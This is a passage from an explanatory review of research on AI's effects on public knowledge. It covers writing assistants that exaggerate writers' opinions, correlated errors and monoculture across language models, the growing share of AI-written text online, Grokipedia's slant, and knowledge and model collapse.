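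The researchers biased these writing assistants on purpose, so the results belong with those on deliberate persuasion. An ordinary assistant that leans slightly to the left would presumably have a smaller effect, but these experiments do not show how much smaller.

### How AI help changes the opinions others perceive

Ordinary writing assistants can change how readers see a writer's opinions, even when the assistants haven't been instructed to favour a side. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in Britain.

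In the main study, each writer received three political proposals from a balanced set of 100. For each one, the writer rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and their own. Readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

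The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. All three models produced similar changes overall. The changes were largest when the model worked only from the rating or the list of reasons, but they also appeared when it rewrote a finished paragraph.

The assistant made people on either side of an issue sound more committed to the position they already held, which differs from a left-right slant. In the formula for a link in the chain, *s*′ = *k* × *s* + *a*, *s* is here the writer's own lean, and the assistant raises *k* above 1. If the effect is equal on both sides, the average opinion in a set of posts stays the same, but the two sides appear further apart.

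Writers did little to correct this. They edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. Most said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, but a warning that it tends to do so did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often.

A person's unaided paragraph may not always be a better guide to their opinion than the AI version, though the word "distorts" implies that it is. Of the writers who preferred the AI version, 52 percent said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Someone who struggles to write may sound less certain than they are. But writers also preferred the AI version because it was clearer, so their choice does not prove that it was more faithful to their opinion.

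In follow-up studies, AI-assisted paragraphs also persuaded readers more than human ones, by 1.41 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.87 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no significant advantage when it had changed this little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion makes the text more persuasive. But AI changed perceptions most when the original writing was weak, so the AI-assisted paragraphs may have been more persuasive simply because they were clearer.

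The exaggeration was hard to remove without making the assistant less appealing. Instructing the assistant to preserve the writer's position had no reliable effect. Another method was to generate several versions and choose the one that a trained model predicted would best match the writer's position. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent.

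## What happens when many applications share the same models

A slant that barely changes one reader's views can still matter if it shifts millions in the same direction. Monoculture, in which many decision-makers or products rely on the same model or component, makes that more likely. Two products built on one model won't give identical answers, so the effect on the public depends on how similar their answers remain and whether the products make the same mistakes.

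### Why independent errors cancel and shared ones don't

Suppose *N* sources estimate the same quantity, such as how much a carbon tax would add to fuel prices. Each source's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two sources have correlation *r*. The variance of their average combines *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = [*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rσ*²] / *N*² = *σ*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

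If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the variance falls to *σ*²/*N*. Otherwise, only the second term shrinks as *N* grows. The table shows the result for 50 sources.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average, as a share of one source's | Number of independent sources that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.804 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, adding more sources is almost useless. A thousand of them would still leave the variance at 0.80.

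The formula covers only errors that vary around an average. If every source also leans 5 points to the left, their average does too, whether there are 50 sources or 5,000. The correlation doesn't reveal this shared lean, because calculating it involves subtracting each source's average.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

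### How similar models' mistakes are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

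The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always answer about 50 percent will both be about 0.5 too low when the event happens and about 0.5 too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly even if they have never shared information.

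Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because two models can both be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. This figure was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, but about 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Switching to an equally accurate model from another company therefore does little to make errors more independent.

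A majority vote among models can fail to correct the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A user who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

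Some of this agreement may have an innocent explanation. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that the usual baseline for two independent models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ is that both will be right, or both wrong, on a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of the questions. This ignores how difficult each question is. Suppose half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 90 percent right, and half are hard, so that each gets 50 percent right. Both models have an accuracy of 70 percent, and the baseline is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58 percent. But two independent models would match on 82 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall. The extra 8 points come only from difficulty.

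When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty on the same two question sets that Kim, Garg and colleagues used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. They also found that this adjustment can hide a blind spot shared by all the models, because it treats questions that many models get wrong as hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, these seemed unrelated to one another, but a correlation between them appeared as they added other companies' models.

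This dispute matters more for explaining why models agree than it does to users, who get the same wrong answer from different chatbots whether the models share training data or the question is hard for all of them.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Monoculture can do harm even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own ranking of the candidates, which is independent of its rival's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for any firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

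If both firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked the candidates independently, it would often get its own first choice, who can be a better hire than the second choice of a slightly more accurate algorithm.

This example uses invented numbers and one of the paper's ranking models. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does 59.8 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

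| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 6.18, when each would have had 6.21 if neither had adopted it.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt and that lowers the total quality of their hires.

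The losses can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples they are about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect. An algorithm that is accurate enough makes everyone better off, because its second choice is nearly always the second-best candidate.

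### Measuring whether systems fail the same people

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure harm to the firms. Bommasani and colleagues instead measure outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with:

homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

Homogenization is the share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share they would all fail if their errors were independent. Suppose three banks' systems wrongly reject 20, 20 and 10 percent of good applicants. If the errors were independent, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4 percent, or 4 applicants in 1,000. If all three instead reject 20 in 1,000, homogenization is 5. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so audits of one bank at a time would miss the difference.

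Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar problem with real CVs. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). With language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap.

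To find out what causes homogenization, Bommasani and colleagues varied what the systems shared. When they trained systems for different tasks on the same people's records instead of separate samples, homogenization generally rose while average accuracy hardly changed. Homogenization was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. For images, the researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to their prediction, systems trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than systems built on CLIP, a shared foundation model. They suggest that the systems trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training data protected against this. For text, training only a thin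 new layer on top of a shared model produced the most uniform failures, but a method that left 99.92 percent of the model's parameters unchanged produced about the same homogenization as retraining all of them. The number of shared parameters therefore does not reliably predict how uniformly systems will fail.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain why shared data matters. Some errors come from randomness in training, and retraining on the same data may avoid them. Retraining won't fix errors that come from gaps in the data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a certain group, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group. Every system trained on such a sample will have no data on the group. If ten systems each had their own random sample, the chance that all ten samples missed the group would be about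 1 in 22,000. Developers of language models draw on much of the same public web text, so their models could share such gaps.

### From hiring to beliefs

The hiring result depends on scarcity. Once one firm has hired the best candidate, the other can't. But any number of people can hold the same true belief, so the specific loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan prove does not apply to people who read the same AI answers.

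A different collective loss does carry over. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that everyone will reject the same person, but finds the informational objection more compelling: a society with one algorithm loses the "wisdom of crowds" and explores fewer unfamiliar options. The averaging formula shows how this can happen even as each person becomes better informed. Suppose 50 voters estimate the effect of a policy, with a typical error of 10 points and a correlation of 0.1. They then switch to AI assistants, which halve the typical error to 5 points but raise the correlation to 0.8. (These figures are invented.)

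| | Typical error of one voter | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 points | √(100 × 0.118) = 3.4 points |
| After | 5 points | √(25 × 0.804) = 4.5 points |

Every voter has a good reason to use the assistant, yet the group's average estimate gets worse. The assistants would have to reduce the typical error to about 3.8 points before the group's average was as accurate as it would be without them. The loss of accuracy in the average matters most where a society relies on averages, as in elections and markets, and less where people act on their own beliefs, as when they decide whether to take a medicine.

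The homogenization ratio can also measure omissions if leaving out a relevant fact counts as a "failure". If three assistants each omit a fact 30 percent of the time, and their omissions are independent, someone who asks all three will miss the fact 2.7 percent of the time. The real figure could be much higher because models tend to trust similar news outlets.

All of this depends on people absorbing what the models write. Spiro tested whether they do with 179 Metaculus forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the language models' predictions, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. This is weak evidence of safety because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and because the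 forecasters were much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them. Members of the public who use a chatbot to learn about a subject are less accurate than the chatbot, so they have more reason to accept its answers.

### Counting the distinct claims that models make

Epistemic diversity is the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of texts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured it for 27 models on 155 topics. These included general topics, such as democracy, and historical events and figures from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 requests based on what real users ask, which produced 1.7 million responses. A language model split the responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other, so that different wordings of the same claim counted as one.

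They scored each set of claims with the Hill-Shannon measure, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of all statements that make claim *i*. Suppose two models each make 100 statements about the minimum wage, covering the same four claims. The first model makes each claim 25 times, so *D* = 4. The second makes one claim 70 times and the others 10 times each. Its sum is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and *D* = e^0.940 = 2.56. Although both models mention four claims, the second is only as diverse as a model that divides its statements equally among about two and a half.

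Rare claims take longer to appear in a sample, which would make a diverse model look less diverse than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how completely each sample covered what the model would say, and trimmed the samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

Diversity rose between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen. The largest single increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is good evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform. But every model remained less diverse than a baseline made from the top 40 Google results for each topic. The baseline scored 3,110 on average, and the most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621.

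Retrieval made answers considerably more diverse. Models scored about 940 on average without it, and adding search results raised scores by about 660. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 220 higher and large models about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known claims. A company that moves to a larger model for better accuracy may therefore narrow the range of claims its users read.

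The gains from retrieval were largest for general topics and for countries including the United States, India and France, possibly because the searches ran from a US location. The models' own knowledge was also skewed towards English-language accounts. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles for eight countries. For five of them, the claims covered the English articles significantly better than the local-language ones, and the reverse was not true for any country.

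The search baseline drew on 40 pages and the retrieval systems on 20, which may account for part of the gap between their scores. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the baseline describes what a population could find rather than what one person would see. The measure also ignores accuracy, so a model that invented a new falsehood in every answer would score very well.

### Different models, the same argument

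Two models can also draw on many facts and still argue the same case. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, with the writers of 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *The New York Times*. The models answered the same questions. Another model identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other in the same group and debate overlapped with it.

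Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Others wrote about cultural differences in hygiene, the religious meaning of purification or the futility of trying to control messy suburban life.

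The gap is real, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The newspaper invited its contributors, presumably to get different views, so they may have disagreed more than ordinary writers would. The researchers also sampled several essays from each model but kept only one representative argument, which removes any variety within a model. The 3.4 percent figure therefore measures how often the models' typical answers differ. It is still the relevant figure for people who each ask one question and use the first reply.

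The models' supporting points were also more alike. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. People more often used a specific case, such as the damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models relied on general appeals to research or abstract principles. The models also took a strong side less often, in 63.4 percent of essays on yes-or-no questions compared with 76.1 percent for people. This is compatible with the finding that AI help makes writers sound more extreme, because in that experiment the model was given a person's opinion to express, and here it was given only a question.

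Asking the models for variety recovered some of the missing arguments. When Kim, Chang and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. But a single model still covered only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 73.9 percent, including 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 percent of those that just one person had made. Many of the new arguments did not appear in the human essays. The models may have found good arguments that people had missed, or produced weak ones to satisfy the request.

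Post-training could be reinforcing the convergence. Kim, Chang and colleagues had six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, compare essays with common and unique arguments. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59 to 75 percent of debates. A developer who trains a model with such an evaluator would push it towards common arguments. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake. An argument may be common because it is good, and the study did not test whether the unique arguments were better.

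### Which topics gain and which disappear

A diversity score shows that something is missing from a set of answers, but not what. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of eight open model families on 64 versions of a request for the best solution to climate change. They sampled each request 50 times and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

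Post-training made renewable energy and energy efficiency much more common. It made social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less common. Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear in the larger post-trained models, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20 percent of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 92 percent, which is still a large increase but less than fivefold.

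The same thing happened when they asked about poverty and homelessness. Universal basic income and retraining came up more often, and landlord and pension reforms less often. Some ideas popular on the left gained and others lost, so the narrowing does not follow a simple left-right pattern. An auditor who placed the answers on a political scale could miss it, even though it affects which policies users think of as options.

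The effect varies between models. The fast commercial models available in early 2026, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the open models. Telling models to brainstorm before answering made their answers slightly more varied. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically on climate questions, stayed closest to the variety of the base models. The requests also encouraged narrow answers by asking for the best or most promising approach, often in a single sentence.

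These findings are compatible with the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues report. They compared successive generations of finished assistants, whereas Peter and colleagues compared assistants with their own base models. Newer assistants can make more varied claims than older ones and still be narrower than their base models.

### When convergence is harmless

It is good for every assistant to give the same correct date for an election, because more varied answers would have to include wrong ones. The same is true of well-established findings, such as the safety of common vaccines. Peter and colleagues also note that some narrowing is desirable, since post-training removes toxic and irrelevant answers along with useful ones.

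Agreement between models can't show that an answer belongs in this group, because models can also agree on wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though it tested only 46 shared questions. That evidence has to come from outside the models, such as from an official record or a body of experiments.

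Many questions have more than one good answer. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's. Getting only this proof is fine for someone who wants to know whether the statement is true, but less useful for a student who wants to learn different methods of proof. When asked to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 percent of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Although one essay about Einstein does no harm, millions of them concentrate attention on a physicist who is already very well known.

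Users can get more variety by asking for it. In a related test on well-known people in various professions, models named many more valid people when asked for alternatives, but they also made more mistakes. Qwen 2.5 gave invalid names 71 percent of the time under repeated requests. Most users have no reason to ask for alternatives to an answer that already looks complete.

Political questions often combine questions of fact with questions of judgment. If the evidence is strong, assistants should agree on whether a carbon tax reduces emissions. But if every assistant offers the same two considerations on whether a country should adopt one, users miss other reasons they might have found persuasive, even if both considerations are accurate.

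Convergence is hardest to judge when the evidence is incomplete. Kirsten and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who argues that a community can settle on an inferior theory if its members agree too early. An assistant that always presents the leading theory may give each user the best available answer. But if nearly everyone asks such an assistant, fewer people will look into the alternatives, and a mistaken theory could take longer to correct.

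## How AI-written text returns to the public record and to training

Most AI answers reach only one person. But people also publish what models write, and that text can reach readers who never use AI. For example, a local newspaper might run a story that a reporter drafted with a model. A search assistant could then cite the story, a user could repeat the assistant's answer in a blog post, and a developer could later collect both pages to train a new model. In distillation, developers deliberately train a model on another model's outputs, but this can also happen without anyone intending it or knowing which text came from AI.

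### How much published text comes from AI

Researchers estimate the amount of AI text with detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it catches. Researchers who know both can correct the raw count:

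true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate version of this correction. Their main detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-written English text in tests. At those rates, if the detector flagged 27 percent of English pages today, about 33 percent would actually be AI-written.

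In a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, about 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8 percent for English-only pages and 17.0 percent for pages without English, though the second figure is less certain because the detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in languages other than English. The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

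The Pew Research Center (2026) also analysed English pages from Common Crawl, but found strong signs of AI authorship in only about 10 percent, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Missed AI text can't explain most of the gap, because dividing 10 percent by 0.725 gives only 14 percent. More likely, Pew used a stricter threshold, while Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that people wrote and AI edited. This distinction matters because a model that corrects someone's grammar has less chance to pass on a slant than one that writes the whole page.

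AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group, which includes Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5 percent in the least central, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites therefore sees AI text on a smaller share of pages than the overall figure.

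Newspapers show a similar pattern. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector, which labelled 9.1 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but an outside test put the detector's false positive rate at 0.08 percent. At that rate, only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be wrongly flagged.

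AI use was highest in weather reports, where a political slant hardly matters. But at *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of opinion articles and 0.7 percent of news articles. Guest writers of the flagged opinion articles included senators and chief executives. Readers seldom know about the AI use. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from the wider newspaper sample and found that only 7 disclosed it.

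*Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that more than 5 percent of new Wikipedia articles contained passages that AI had probably written, and that these articles were often biased or of lower quality. The apparent source of that figure, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), set its detectors to flag 1 percent of older articles, so false positives could account for about a fifth of the new articles flagged. Automated writing on Wikipedia predates language models. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), software generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions.

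In a study quoted by FlowingData (2026), Dolezal and colleagues classified about 35 percent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They linked the increase in AI text to less variety in meaning and a more positive tone, but found no significant evidence that factual accuracy had declined.

### How often AI search cites AI text

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classified about 16 percent of those as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8 percent, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 7.3 percent.

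The true share is probably higher than 16 percent. In a test, Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts but missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the corrected share would be about 23 percent (0.16 / 0.69), still below the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. The comparison is rough because the studies define AI text differently, but it gives no sign that search products prefer AI-written pages.

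These products find AI text on obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9 percent of the AI-generated pages. Drawing on many little-known sites gives a search product more variety, but makes it harder to check how each site produces its text. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the AI-generated pages were less accurate or more slanted than the others.

### An encyclopedia that one company's model writes

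Grokipedia brings much of this loop together. xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Elon Musk considers biased. The company's model, Grok, writes the articles and accepts or rejects suggested changes.

Grokipedia still depends heavily on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles available at launch. Of these, 56 percent carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. The two encyclopedias differed more in their sources.

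| Measure at launch | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia's own list naturally favours Wikipedia, but independent ratings of websites gave a similar result. The last row exaggerates the difference in standards, because Grokipedia's articles cited about twice as many sources, so each article had more chances to include a bad one. The figures also describe Grokipedia's first version. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reports that its average article about a politician later shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500.

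*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares how the two encyclopedias describe American politicians. A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the difference between these probabilities, averaged over its sentences. For example, both encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

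For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the relationship was roughly

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where ideology runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum instead of favouring a party. The formula supports only part of that conclusion. A politician at the exact centre still gets an article 0.067 further right than Wikipedia's, and only those more liberal than about −0.3 get one further left. On average, Republicans' articles moved right by 0.125 and Democrats' did not move. The classifier also can't reliably distinguish support for a politician's views from a description of them, so some of the stretching may come from articles that say more about policy.

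*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four models, including Grok, to judge articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. The percentages depend heavily on the judge, since DeepSeek rated 87 percent of all articles neutral and Claude 25 percent, but every judge found more bias in Grokipedia.

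Americans in Hall's survey rated Grok's answers as left-leaning, though Grok looks right-wing in some other tests. The results don't contradict each other, because American public opinion and Wikipedia are different baselines. But an audit of the chatbot would have been a poor way to predict Grokipedia's slant.

Because one company controls every correction to Grokipedia, corrections can stop altogether. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign of changes to articles after April 24, while 13,002 suggestions waited for review. Grokipedia was accepting edits again by October, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). During the freeze, outdated statements could still spread through other products. DiResta and Robertson cite a March estimate of 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across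 AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

### Whether a slant grows as it circulates

A simple calculation shows how recycled text could strengthen a slant. Suppose human-written text leans *h* points to the left, and the training of each new model adds another *a* points. If AI text makes up a share *q* of the training data and carries the previous model's slant *s*, the next model's slant is

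*s*′ = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qs* + *a*.

Over many generations, the slant settles at *h* + *a*/(1 − *q*). With invented values of *h* = 2 and *a* = 4, it settles at 6 points without any AI text, 7.3 points when *q* is 0.24, and 10 points when *q* is 0.5. The slant grows but eventually levels off, as long as some human text remains and its lean stays the same.

The middle figure probably overstates the present effect, because many of the pages in the 24 percent contain only some AI text, and texts from different models can have opposite slants. But the calculation also leaves out any slant that people absorb from AI answers and repeat in their own writing. That would raise *h* too, and no detector would flag the text.

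### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is the hypothesis that reliance on AI progressively narrows the range of knowledge people can reach. Andrew Peterson modeled it formally in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025). His model represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.

People in the model repeatedly choose between two ways to learn. They can pay the full cost of a traditional method, such as searching an archive, which may turn up something from any part of the distribution. Or they can pay less for an AI answer, which comes only from the middle. They benefit when what they learn brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they judge the value of each method by its past results. In simplified form, a person chooses the traditional method if

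*v*(traditional) − *v*(AI) > *d* × *c*,

where *v* is the expected value of what they learn, *c* is the full cost and *d* is the discount on AI. If the full cost is 10 and the discount is 20 percent, the traditional method has to be worth at least 2 more.

What people learn then becomes public knowledge. As an invented example, suppose public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent findings, and 5 percent of findings from traditional methods come from the tails. If everyone uses those methods, the chance that none of the 100 findings comes from the tails is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. If 80 percent of people switch to AI, only 1 percent of findings come from the tails, and the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. In Peterson's main simulation, a 20 percent discount left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did.

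This result depends on the assumption that AI answers come only from the middle of the distribution. If they came from the whole distribution, a discount would let people learn more for the same money without thinning the tails. The collapse also depends on people being slow to notice what they are missing. As rare knowledge gets scarcer, each new piece becomes more valuable, so people have a reason to pay for it again.

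The main assumption fits some uses of AI better than others. Models often converge on the same arguments, but the diversity of their claims rose between 2022 and 2025 in most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested. Search results increased it further. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also credits AI with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. An AI answer with one unusual fact broadens the knowledge of someone who would never have visited an archive.

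### How model collapse differs

In model collapse, models get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). It does not depend on what people choose to read. Knowledge collapse could happen even if models never got worse, because people could stop looking beyond what the models usually provide.

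Repeated sampling is enough to cause model collapse. Suppose a very simple model estimates the average and variance of *M* numbers, then generates *M* new numbers from which the next model learns. The standard estimate of the variance is slightly too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. After *n* generations, the expected variance is

*σ*² × (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ.

When each new model is trained on 100 numbers generated by the previous one, only 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Rare values disappear first, and later models can't recover them because they never see the original data.

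Keeping human data in the mix changes the outcome considerably. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original data in each generation of a small language model, its performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. In their linear model, replacing all the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as after one. If developers keep the human data and add an equal amount of new AI data each time, the error grows by at most a factor of

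1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

This is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.64, even though the human share of the data keeps shrinking.

The web is closer to the second case, since new AI pages mostly join older human ones. A severe collapse therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older data. But even if a model's average error stays limited, the model can get worse on subjects that few people write about.

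### Whether different models slow the decline

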